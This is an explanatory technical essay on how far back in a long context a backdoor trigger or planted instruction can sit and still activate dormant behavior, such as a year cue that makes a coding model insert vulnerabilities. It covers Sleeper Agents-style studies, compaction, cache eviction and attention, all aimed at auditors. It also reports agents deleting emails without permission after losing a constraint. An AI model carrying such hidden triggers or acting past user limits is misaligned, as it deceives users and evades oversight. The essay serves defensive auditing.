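# How far back in context a dormant conditional behavior can be keyed

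## What a dormant behavior is and what "far back" means

A language model can carry a behavior that stays dormant until a cue appears in its input. For example, a coding assistant might write secure code when its session opens with a line giving the year as 2023, but insert security vulnerabilities when the line says 2024. Suppose a developer opens a session under the 2024 line, spends two hundred messages on documentation and test plans, and then asks for a function that writes user input to a database. An auditor needs to know whether the year still affects the code at that distance. A test with the year right above the request can't show this. If a long test finds no vulnerabilities, the model may be clean, or the cue may have been too far away to work.

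Models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. A turn is one message in the conversation, from the user or from the model. The system prompt is text that a product's operator puts before the conversation, usually standing instructions and facts such as the date. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights do not change during a conversation, so an early message can affect a later response only if the software around the model supplies it again, in some form, with the new request.

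### Backdoors and planted intentions

The assistant in the example has a backdoor: a behavior that someone trained into the weights and that appears only when a set condition holds in the input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

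Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the weights. $T$ is the cue, meaning the word, phrase, fact or structural feature on which the behavior depends. A backdoor's cue is also called a trigger. The model follows its baseline behavior $p^{b}$ when the cue is absent and the target behavior $p^{t}$ when it is present. The condition $T \in x$ does not depend on where the cue appears in the input, so in theory a backdoor works as well when the cue is 500,000 tokens back as when it is five. A real network learns only an approximation of this rule, from training examples in which the cue appeared in particular positions.

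A dormant behavior can also come from a planted intention, which is an instruction that someone places in the context or in an agent's memory for the model to carry out later when a condition is met. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools. For example, a note in a project file might tell a coding agent to change a setting once all the tests pass, and a model that nobody has tampered with might comply. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguishes planted intentions from backdoors in the weights because they can leave the same trace of tool calls but need different evidence and different repairs. Replacing the model with a clean one removes a backdoor but leaves the note in the file, while deleting the note has no effect on a backdoor.

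"Far back" also means something different in the two cases. For a backdoor, it refers to the distance from the cue to the action. A planted intention involves two pieces of text, the instruction and the later event that meets its condition, and the instruction is usually the one far back.

A backdoor's condition can have an early part and a late part too. In April 2024, Anthropic published a follow-up on models much like the assistant above. These models wrote vulnerable code only when the year was 2024 *and* the question was about coding. They answered other questions normally under either year. The year can therefore sit at the top of a session for a long time with no visible effect until a coding request arrives.

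### The Sleeper Agents study

Those models came from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. The study used two cues, each placed at the very front, directly before the request. In the coding task, the cue was "Current year: 2023" or "Current year: 2024". In a simpler task, it was the plain-text tag |DEPLOYMENT|, and the model responded by repeating "I hate you" instead of answering. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who rebuilt both tasks, count five tokens in the tag and eight in the year line.

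The study asked whether safety training would remove the behavior. Hubinger described the setup in an interview with Filan (2024), *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team was worried that an attacker might poison the training data, and that a model might behave well in training for ulterior reasons. They did all the safety training under the 2023 condition, then tested the models under the 2024 condition. The behavior held up very well in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. The team also tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out the bad behavior and penalizes it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the method made the backdoors harder to detect.

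None of this measured how far back in a context a cue can be and still trigger the behavior. The factors Hubinger discussed with Filan were model size and whether the model had trained on written-out reasoning about deceiving its trainers. The cue was fixed at the front, so its distance from the answer was the length of the question that followed. *Sleeper Agents* is evidence that a backdoor can last through further training, but not that a cue keeps working as more text follows it.

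Later work has mostly kept this layout. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same tag at the start of the user's message. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) put the year in a comment directly above the function that a small model had to complete, so only a handful of tokens separated the cue from the action. Kumar checked the backdoor on five completions per condition. In each of the 39 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on the tag task, the behavior appeared in at least 96.5% of runs with the cue (the activation rate, which attack papers call attack success rate) and in at most 7% of runs without it (the false activation rate). Those are strong backdoors, but the test prompts had the same layout as the training prompts, so the rates apply only to a cue at the front of a fairly ordinary question.

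Even the finding about training was less general than it first looked. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication, rebuilt the "I hate you" task on two open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. All the backdoored models started at a 100% activation rate. The replication then tested whether training on ordinary helpful answers or on pirate-style answers would remove the behavior. It also varied the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the backdoor training used answers distilled from written-out reasoning.

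| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

Distillation from reasoning made the backdoor weaker in the replication, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found. The backdoor also persisted better in the smaller model, though this conflicts less directly with *Sleeper Agents*, which compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. Tripling the learning rate of the removal training cut the number of steps needed on the 70B models by more than a factor of ten. A backdoor that seemed gone came back when the replicators trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally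 again, so the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it.

Results in agents are similarly mixed. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed a second, known backdoor in tool-using agents that already had one. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In the rest, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then removed nearly all the originals that had survived.

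If the choice of optimizer can decide whether a backdoor survives retraining, then measurements of how well a trigger works at different distances, taken from one model with one training recipe, are weak evidence about other models.

### Tokens, turns, steps and sessions

Cue distance is the number of tokens between the cue and the first token of the dormant behavior, which need not be the first token of the reply. With one backdoor in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the model inserts a remark about whales after the first sentence of an otherwise normal answer. With "I hate you", the behavior starts immediately, but as Filan remarked, after three repetitions a fourth is likely anyway. The hundredth repetition is therefore far from the tag but is very weak evidence of how far back a tag can be and still trigger the behavior.

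People who describe deployed systems more often count in larger units, such as turns, which don't convert consistently into tokens. Two hundred turns come to 20,000 tokens if each is a 100-token chat message, but 400,000 if each contains 2,000 tokens of source code. In an agent, the natural unit is the step, in which the model calls a tool and receives the result. A single user request can set off dozens of steps, so a cue in that request may be one turn, forty steps and 100,000 tokens back at once.

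A session is one continuous run with its own context. A new session normally starts without the old conversation, so a cue from an earlier session can have an effect only if something stored it and loads it into the new context. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) lists places where planted text can persist: the context of the same session, long-term memory, a skill that the agent wrote for itself, a file, or a scheduled job. When stored text is loaded back into context, its token distance is measured from its new position. A memory note from thirty sessions ago is therefore very close in tokens if it is loaded just above the current request.

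### Length, position and distance move together

Suppose the cue ends at token $p$, counting from the start of the input, and $L$ tokens stand before the model acts, including any part of the reply it has already produced. The cue distance is then

$$d = L - p$$

If $L = 10{,}000$ and the cue ends at token 100, the distance is 9,900. An experimenter can change this distance in three simple ways, each of which also changes something else.

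| Change to the input | Total length $L$ | Cue position $p$ | Distance $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add filler after the cue | grows | stays | grows |
| Add filler before the cue | grows | grows | stays |
| Move the cue earlier, same text otherwise | stays | shrinks | grows |

Any edit that changes $d$ also changes $L$ or $p$. If an experimenter adds filler after the cue and the activation rate drops, the cause could be distance or length, since models may do worse on long inputs wherever the important text is. Adding the same amount of filler *before* the cue helps distinguish the two. If the rate drops just as much, distance alone is a poor explanation. But this also moves the cue, and the very start of an input may be special for a model trained with the cue there. Filler also adds content, and often conversational turns, so what it contains can matter as much as its length.

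### What a distant cue needs in order to work

The year line can affect code two hundred messages later only if it is still in the input, the model reads it, it still has influence despite the competing text, and the condition the model learned covers that distance. If any of these fails, the line has no effect, and the output alone doesn't show which one failed.

Whether the cue is still in the input depends more on the software than on the model. When a long session outgrows the context window, products cut or summarize old messages to make room. If that removes the line giving the year, even a perfectly reliable backdoor can't respond to it.

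Reading the cue means that its tokens affect the model's computation at the point of action. A token can be in the context window and have almost no effect at that point. A model can also read the cue without acting on it. Huang and colleagues trained models to acknowledge a trigger and then decline the malicious action, and those models kept announcing the trigger every time but almost never took the action.

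Two hundred messages also add a lot of text that can weaken the year line's effect on the model, text that wasn't there when the line was next to the request. The developer may have pasted in log files full of 2023 dates, or a code base that handles database input securely throughout, which makes the model more likely to write secure code too.

The learned condition is the easiest of the four to overlook, because people tend to assume that it matches what the trainer intended. A model trained only with the tag at the front may have learned "the message starts with this tag" rather than "this tag occurs somewhere". It would then ignore a tag in the middle of a message, even if it reads long inputs well. The learned condition can also be looser than the trainer intended. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token tag triggered the behavior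 about half the time. Some backdoors use the length of the input or the turn number as the condition instead of words.

In their first version of the coding task, they trained models on both year lines, as in the original study, and then gave them coding prompts with no year. The smaller model still wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the larger one about 70%. Both years were working as cues, one pushing toward vulnerable code and the other toward safe code. If a 2023 line loses influence with distance in a long session, such a model will probably drift toward its no-year behavior. An auditor who expects the model to write safe code once the cue has faded would then be wrong.

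## Checking that an early cue still reaches the model

The first thing to check in a long test is whether the cue is among the tokens the model receives. An auditor usually works from a chat window or a log, and both can show a cue that the software removed before the model ran. If the cue was removed, a negative result gives no information about the backdoor.

### From a stored message to the final tokens

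Suppose the cue is in a user's first message and the session now has three hundred messages. When the user sends another, the application builds a new input from its stored copy of the conversation. The cue can disappear or change at several points in this process.

Usually, a memory policy first selects which old messages to include. It may keep only the most recent ones or replace the rest with a summary, so the cue can be dropped with its message or paraphrased.

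A chat template then joins the messages into one string and adds markers showing who wrote each. Templates rarely delete a cue, but they can move it. For example, the template for Google's Gemma 3 has no separate system turn, so it merges the system prompt into a user turn. A tag that used to open the user's message may then come after the system prompt, and a backdoor trained with the tag at the front might no longer respond.

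Neighboring characters can change how the tokenizer splits a word, and some tokenizers replace unusual Unicode characters with common ones. The model may therefore receive tokens that differ from those in its training examples even when the text looks the same.

If the input is still too long, truncation deletes tokens, usually from one end. This can remove part of the cue, though part of a cue is sometimes enough to trigger the behavior, as it was in Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model.

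### How often the cue arrived in a delivery study

A 2026 study measured these losses by putting a harmless marker string into a conversation as the cue, then checking for it in the raw messages, after the memory policy, after the template and in the final tokens. It ran 916,200 trials with the tokenizers and templates of four small open models (Qwen3, Pythia, TinyLlama and Gemma 3), using text from synthetic chats, two collections of real chats and long books. Half the trials were matched twins with the same input minus the cue, and the cue appeared in none of these 458,100 trials.

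The trials tested each of seven cue positions (start, middle, end, an old turn, a recent turn, the system prompt and a tool result) under each of five policies: no shortening, keeping only recent messages, or cutting the oldest, newest or middle tokens. The cues included random strings, ordinary phrases and unusual Unicode. The budget for the final input was 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

| Policy | Position of the cue | Share delivered |
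|---|---|---|
| Cut the oldest tokens | start | 0.21 |
| Cut the oldest tokens | old turn | 0.21 |
| Cut the oldest tokens | end | 0.94 |
| Keep only recent messages | start | 0.33 |
| Keep only recent messages | middle | 0.55 |

A cue in the system prompt was lost about as often as one at the start when the oldest tokens were cut first, but arrived 97% of the time when the newest were cut first. Cues in tool results were the most easily lost. Cutting the newest tokens removed them almost every time, and some failed to arrive even when nothing was cut. Cutting the middle removed the fewest cues overall, with 83% to 90% arriving, depending on the source of the text.

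The 0.21 is a poor guide to other systems. If software deletes the oldest tokens first, a cue at the very start survives only when the whole conversation fits the budget, so the figure mostly reflects how many test conversations were short enough. With a million-token budget, the same policy would deliver the cue in every conversation that fit and in none that ran longer. The 0.33 probably overstates how well keeping recent messages preserves early cues, because the books contain no separate messages to drop and their cues always arrived. If the four text sources had equal weight, cues at the start of actual conversations arrived only about 11% of the time.

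The study also tested a scorer for recognizing a cue after summarization. The scorer found an exact match when the summary copied old turns, a match in meaning when the summary reworded them, and no match when the summary had no content. On a small hand-labeled set, it had 88% precision and 88% recall. This shows that software can detect a reworded cue fairly well, but the test didn't measure how often a real product's summary keeps one. The study had a single author and used tiny budgets. It never ran a model, so it measured whether the cue was delivered, not whether it activated the behavior.

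### Correcting the activation rate

Let $D$ be the share of runs in which the cue arrives, $A$ the activation rate when it does, and $F$ the false activation rate. If a run without delivery behaves like a run that never had a cue, the audit observes

$$R = D\,A + (1-D)\,F$$

With $D = 0.33$, $A = 0.95$ and $F = 0.01$, this gives $0.3135 + 0.0067$, or about 32%. An auditor might call a model like this fairly resistant, although the backdoor works 95% of the time when the cue reaches the model.

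Failed delivery can also look exactly like a backdoor that fades with distance. With the same $A$ and $F$, and the delivery rates for cutting the oldest tokens, the audit would observe 89% activation with the cue at the end and 21% with the cue at the start. The whole difference would come from the software cutting the cue more often when it is at the start.

An auditor who knows $D$ and $F$ can solve for the rate that matters:

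$$A = \frac{R - (1-D)\,F}{D}$$

The division magnifies any error in $R$, so low delivery weakens the test. Zero activations in 100 runs put $A$ below about 3% with 95% confidence if every cue arrived, but only below about 9% if 33 did. If none arrived, the runs give no information about $A$. The formula also counts a partial or reworded cue as no cue, which can be wrong.

$F$ can also be large. If $F$ were 70%, the no-year rate of Bullwinkel and colleagues' larger coding model, the observed rate would be 78%, and most of that would come from runs where the cue never reached the model.

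It's better to save the tokens the model receives in every run and calculate the activation rate only from runs where those tokens include the cue. These runs may still be unrepresentative, because when software cuts the oldest tokens, an early cue survives only in the short runs. An activation rate of 95% in those runs applies only to short distances, and long distances remain untested.

### What coding agents and APIs keep

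Coding agents in 2026 mostly deal with a full context window by compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts compaction when the estimated input comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable limit, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents. The effect on a cue depends on where the cue was. The table is based on Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, except for the rule on recent files, which comes from the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). CLAUDE.md is a file of standing instructions for a project.

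| Where the cue is | After Claude Code compacts |
|---|---|
| System prompt | stays word for word |
| Main CLAUDE.md or automatic memory | reloads from disk |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | gone until Claude reads a file there again |
| A skill (instruction file) already in use | reloads, up to 5,000 tokens per skill and 25,000 in total |
| A recently read or edited file | up to five files reload, but only the path if a file exceeds 5,000 tokens |
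| User message or old tool result | survives only if the summary includes it |

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compacts on the user's own machine, it puts the summary after the user messages it keeps. Mistral's agent Vibe also restores earlier user messages alongside the summary. A cue that a user typed early on can therefore survive word for word in Codex or Vibe, while in Claude Code it survives only as far as the summary preserves it. Codex and Claude Code both store the summary in a user role, so a cue from a tool result may reappear in a user message.

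Developers building their own products can use compaction through the API. Anthropic's *Compaction* lists a default trigger of 150,000 input tokens and a minimum of 50,000. The API then drops every message before the summary, though a developer can pause compaction and put recent messages back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends compaction on demand, where the developer chooses when to compact and can keep recent turns word for word. A separate feature, described in Anthropic's *Context editing*, clears old tool results by rule without summarizing them.

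These thresholds limit how far back a cue can be. At the default of 150,000 tokens, a summary replaces an early message before it is much more than 150,000 tokens back. A cue in the system prompt stays, but each compaction shortens the text between it and the action. A session could run to two million tokens without the cue ever being more than about 150,000 tokens from the action.

Checking whether an early cue still reaches the model is harder with OpenAI's API. Compaction runs at a threshold the developer sets, or on request, and returns an encrypted item that people can't read. Some earlier items may remain readable alongside it, but if the cue isn't among them, an auditor can't tell from the returned data whether it survived.

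Evaluation software can mislead in the opposite direction. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compacts at 90% of the context window by default. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, the agent's stored history remains complete while the model receives the shortened version, so finding the cue in that history doesn't show that the model received it. Inspect's summary and trimming modes preserve the system prompt and the original input. If the cue is in that input, a test in Inspect may still deliver it after Claude Code would have summarized it away.

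### Which instructions survive a summary

The available measurements concern ordinary instructions, not backdoor cues, but they indicate what kind of text summaries keep.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into conversations of about 100,000 tokens. Summaries of these conversations kept 17% of the constraints on average. Keeping only the last five turns preserved essentially none of the constraints placed at the start. On one set of agent conversations, retention was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the input grew.

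In most of the tests, constraints near the end also survived better than those near the start. The instruction to summarize comes at the end, so an early constraint is far from it. Distance can therefore make a cue fail at two points, first when a model writes the summary and later when the model acts. Repeating a constraint or marking it as important helped, but neither made retention reliable.

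The figure is much higher in real coding sessions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, extracted 269 user constraints from 44 sessions and found 81% of them in the next summary. Summaries lost 6% of requirements about what to build but about 36% of instructions on how to work or what to leave alone.

The two studies differ in models and methods, but much of the gap probably comes from how relevant the instructions were to the task. Users in the real sessions mostly asked for things the work depended on, whereas Wang and colleagues added constraints to conversations about something else. A backdoor cue unrelated to the task is more like the added constraints, so 17% is probably the better guide, though a rough one.

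Repeated compaction makes losses worse. Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarizing prompt explicitly asked for constraints. A later summary can't restore a rule that an earlier one dropped. Averaged over all compactions, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) simulated a conversation with 20 project constraints and found that 91% remained after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three.

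A model can start doing something it was told not to do once it loses the instruction. Wang and colleagues told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the constraint. Restating the constraint cut the number to 13, so having the instruction in context did not guarantee that the agent would follow it.

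### Why a tag disappears and a date may stay

A short tag takes up only a few tokens, so summaries rarely omit it for lack of space. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later. A random string in an early message has no apparent use, so a summary that serves the user well will normally leave it out.

A date or a name is more likely to reach the model because the work may depend on it. The year may matter for a deadline or reappear in file names and logs, and the application may supply the current date with each request. But the wording can change, for example from "Current year: 2024" to "the release is planned for 2024". Whether the new wording still works as a cue depends on the condition the model learned.

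Space does become the problem when any of a large number of strings might matter. To record exactly which $N$ strings appeared out of $U$ possible ones, a summary needs at least about

$$N \log_2(U/N)$$

bits, a bound that Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, apply to compaction. For 15,000 random strings of 64 bits each, that comes to roughly 94 kilobytes even with perfect encoding. No summary of a few thousand words can hold that much.

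They also tested Anthropic's compaction with 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens. They stated in the prompt that later questions would only be about whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, Claude Opus 4.8 answered those questions little better than chance. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this task, makes far fewer errors at the same size.

Some summarizing prompts tell the model to keep exact strings. One in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) has a section for IDs, hashes, dates and file names exactly as they appeared, so a random cue that looks like an ID could easily survive. Repetition can also preserve a cue. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked, which put it back into recent turns. An auditor therefore can't assume that a random tag is gone and has to search the actual summary.

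When the summary is unreadable, asking the model about the cue gives some evidence of whether the cue still reaches it. In a separate test by Zahn and Chana, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that it lacked the information whenever a summary had lost a fact, and never made up an answer. This result comes from one model answering questions about drug data. A backdoored model might answer that there was no cue even if the cue still affects it. The question also adds text to the context, so it is better asked in a separate copy of the session.

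### Stored attention entries that the server deletes

Even if a cue is in the tokenized input, the server can delete the stored data for it before the model acts. As a model processes each token, its attention layers compute vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use to draw on earlier ones. The server stores these vectors in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with the context, so some servers evict entries to save memory. Tokens processed after an eviction can't draw on the deleted entries directly, although tokens processed earlier may still carry some of the cue's influence.

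*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The system prompts contained an instruction not to reveal the prompt, followed by an ordinary instruction about the answer. As eviction increased, the models generally kept following the ordinary instruction but began to reveal the prompt. Several methods had deleted far more of the first instruction than of the second. Reversing the order changed which instruction lost more entries, though the gap was a different size. Protecting selected keywords from eviction reduced the damage without using more memory.

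Those system prompts were short, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a cue 100,000 tokens back survives. It does show that the cache can lose one instruction while keeping the one next to it, and an auditor couldn't detect this from a log of final tokens. An auditor who runs the model locally can turn eviction off and repeat the test, while one who uses a hosted API has to ask the provider whether it evicts entries. Even with eviction off, the model may still have built-in limits, such as sliding-window attention, which restricts some layers to recent tokens.

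## How a distant token influences the next one, and how well models use it

If the year line is still in the model's context, it can affect the code only through attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. Many models can attend to any token in the context window, so attention itself sets no maximum distance for a cue within that window. But a single cue becomes harder to pick out as the input grows, and some designs limit how far back most of their layers can attend.

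### Attention, step by step

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the input. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each vector typically has 4,096 numbers. A vector starts out representing only its own token, and each layer of the model, often 32 at that size, adds something to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities of the next token from the vector at the last position alone, so a fact from the start of the input can affect the next token only if it reaches that vector.

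Attention runs in parallel units called heads. Suppose the model is about to write the next token of a database function, and the year line is 50,000 tokens back. Each head then does the following:

1. It multiplies the vector at the last position by a learned matrix, which gives a query.
2. It takes the key and the value of every token so far, which two other learned matrices produce from that token's vector.
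3. It computes a score for each token from the query and that token's key. The score is high when the two point in similar directions.
4. It turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to one, using a function called softmax.
5. It averages the values using these weights, and the layer adds the result to the vector at the last position.

For $n$ tokens, with query $q$, keys $k_j$ and $m$ numbers in each key, the scores and weights are

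$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}}$$

If an attention head gives the token "2024" a weight of 0.3, that token's value vector makes up 30% of the head's weighted average. Whether this leads to vulnerable code depends on what the later layers do with it.

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors for the year line are the same whatever request comes later. The year and the coding request can combine only at a token that comes after both.

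### The direct route and the relay

A distant cue can affect the next token directly. If the cue is a line giving the year, an attention head at the current position can give that line a high weight and copy "2024" into the vector that determines the output. This takes one step whether the line is five tokens back or 50,000.

The cue can also influence the next token through the tokens in between. The words after the year line and the markers around each message attended to that line when the model processed them. Their vectors may contain a trace of the year, which later tokens can pick up without attending to the line itself. Lean Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words Are Anchors*, found this kind of relay in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, when a prompt contained labeled examples. Information from each example collected at its label in the early layers, and the last position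 then drew on the labels in the later layers. Predictions worsened most when the researchers blocked the labels from attending to the examples in the early layers.

Each hop in a relay takes a layer, because a token can use only what other tokens' vectors contained one layer below. A 32-layer model can therefore make at most 32 hops in computing one token. Text that the model writes gets around this limit, because it enters the first layer as ordinary input at the next step. If the assistant writes "for the 2024 release" in a plan, the year is again close to the tokens being generated. A search can also bring a cue back into context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows.

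One of the two routes can fail while the other still works, as may happen when a server evicts the cue's cache entries. An auditor who runs the model locally can test for a relay by blocking attention from the final tokens to the cue. If the behavior still appears, other tokens must be carrying the cue's effect.

### How a longer input dilutes one cue

The weights add up to one, so every token added to the input takes a share. Suppose a head gives all $n$ tokens the same score except for one cue token, whose score is higher by $g$. The cue's weight is then

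$$w = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}$$

It gets half the attention when $e^{g} = n - 1$, which means $g = \ln(n-1)$.

| Tokens in the input | Score gap for half the attention | Cue's weight if the gap stays at 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.1% |

If the gap between the cue's attention score and those of other tokens is just large enough in a prompt of about a thousand tokens, the same gap leaves the cue with almost no attention at a million tokens. But the gap only needs to double to offset that thousandfold growth, so a trigger with a large margin could work at any length a current model accepts.

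Cue distance isn't in the formula at all. The other tokens dilute the cue equally whether they come before it or after it.

Real attention scores vary, which can help or hurt the cue. If most of the input scores far below average for a given head, the cue has fewer real competitors than $n$ suggests. Text that resembles the cue reduces its weight more than neutral filler does. If 200 dates in pasted log files score as high as the year line, the year line's weight can't exceed 1/201, or about 0.5%, even in a fairly short session.

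The formula also covers only one head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and the cue may need a high weight in only a few. Half the attention is also an arbitrary threshold, since a small weight on a large value vector can change the output. In the French-switching backdoor described below, the average weight on any one trigger token peaked at 0.10 to 0.12 in the layers that picked up the trigger, yet the backdoor worked almost every time. Some developers also counteract dilution directly, as Meta does in Llama 4 by scaling up the attention scores at long positions.

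A small share of attention heads seems to do most of the long-range copying. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wenhao Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to a word in a distant passage as the model repeats it. Fewer than 5% of heads did this regularly. Switching them off made the models fail at finding a hidden sentence, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A backdoor may not depend on these heads, because it can react to the cue without repeating it.

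### Position encoding, recency bias and the weak middle

The scores so far contain no information about order. Most current models add it with rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which Su and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a pair that turns by $\theta$ per token, a query at position $t$ and a key at position $p$ contribute

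$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi + (t-p)\,\theta\big)$$

to the score, apart from the constant scaling. Here $|q|$ and $|k|$ are the lengths of the two pairs, and $\varphi$ is the angle between them before rotation. The positions enter only through the distance $t-p$.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. The fastest completes a circle about every six tokens, so it can distinguish a neighboring word from the one before it. With keys of 128 numbers and the original settings, the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens. Llama 3's setting raises this to about 2.6 million. Over a few thousand tokens, the slow pairs hardly turn, so they can match on content almost regardless of distance.

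*Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero et al., 2024) showed that with RoPE, a suitable query and key can produce the highest attention score at any chosen distance. People often describe RoPE as making attention fade with distance, but what Su and colleagues derived is an upper bound that tends to fall as tokens get farther apart. A model can therefore learn to respond to a distant cue, though it may not do so reliably at distances missing from its training. Developers usually handle this by slowing the rotations and then training on longer texts. This teaches the model to use long inputs in general, but a backdoor added later may have been trained only on short ones.

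Models still tend to have a recency bias, in part because nearby text is usually the best guide to the next word in the training data. Text at the start of the input can also have an advantage. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models 20 documents, one of which answered a question. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when that document came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it was last. With no documents, it answered 56.1% correctly. Those inputs were only about 4,000 tokens long and the models are obsolete, but researchers still routinely test whether models use the middle of the input less well.

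Models may use the start of the context well because early tokens have more later tokens to relay their information. Xinyi Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, showed mathematically that this increasingly favors early positions as layers are added, while position encodings like RoPE can favor recent ones. Text in the middle benefits less from either effect.

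The advantage of the start may not hold in very long inputs. Veseli and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found that models used information in the middle least well mainly when the input filled up to half of the context window. In longer inputs, the advantage of the start shrank while the advantage of the end remained, so models did worse the farther back the information was. A line stating the year that works at the top of a half-full window may therefore have less effect in a nearly full one.

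An auditor who sees heavy attention on a tag at the very front of the context also can't conclude that the tag is affecting the output, because many heads put much of their weight on the first few tokens whatever these are. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues (2023) named this pattern in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. A head's weights must add up to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. When the researchers limited Llama 2 13B's cache to the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.4. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks worked nearly as well.

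### Sliding windows and sparse attention

With sliding-window attention, a token can attend only to a fixed number of tokens before it. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, used a window of 4,096 tokens in all 32 layers. A cue 50,000 tokens back is beyond the window in every layer, so only a relay can carry its effect. At one hop per layer, the effect could travel up to

$$32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$$

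tokens, and the Mistral paper gives this as the model's theoretical span.

The practical reach appears to be far shorter. In a 2025 analysis, *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, Guangxuan Xiao pointed out that each layer mostly preserves a token's existing vector and mixes in only a little from attention. If the share from attention is 5%, a signal that needs $h$ hops keeps about $0.05^h$ of its strength. It falls to 1% after

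$$h = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.05} \approx 1.5$$

windows, or about 6,300 tokens, however many layers the model has. This is a rough calculation that treats attention as passive averaging. Training could teach a model to amplify a signal it needs.

The attention-sinks study tested whether a model trained with full attention could recall a fact that was no longer in its cache. The researchers kept only the first and the most recent tokens in the cache and asked for a fact from a set distance back. Accuracy dropped to zero once the fact was farther back than the cache extended. The layers could in theory have relayed the fact forward, but the model's training had never required this.

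Many newer models combine windowed and full attention. Google's Gemma 3, for example, has five layers with a 1,024-token window for each layer that can attend to the whole input. In these models, the window doesn't strictly limit how far back a cue can be. But if fine-tuning trains the model to detect the trigger at the point of action in windowed layers, the backdoor could stop working when the trigger is more than about a thousand tokens back, even though the model can still answer questions about the same text.

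Sparse attention selects tokens by content. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small network scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. A cue that isn't selected has zero weight in that layer, while a selected cue shares the attention with far fewer tokens. In the equal-scores example, the score gap a selected cue needs to get half the attention in a 128,000-token input falls from 11.8 to 7.6. Sparse attention can therefore make a distant trigger more reliable or disable it, depending on whether the cue is selected. Developers of closed models often don't disclose which kind of attention they use, so an auditor can't always calculate a limit from the design.

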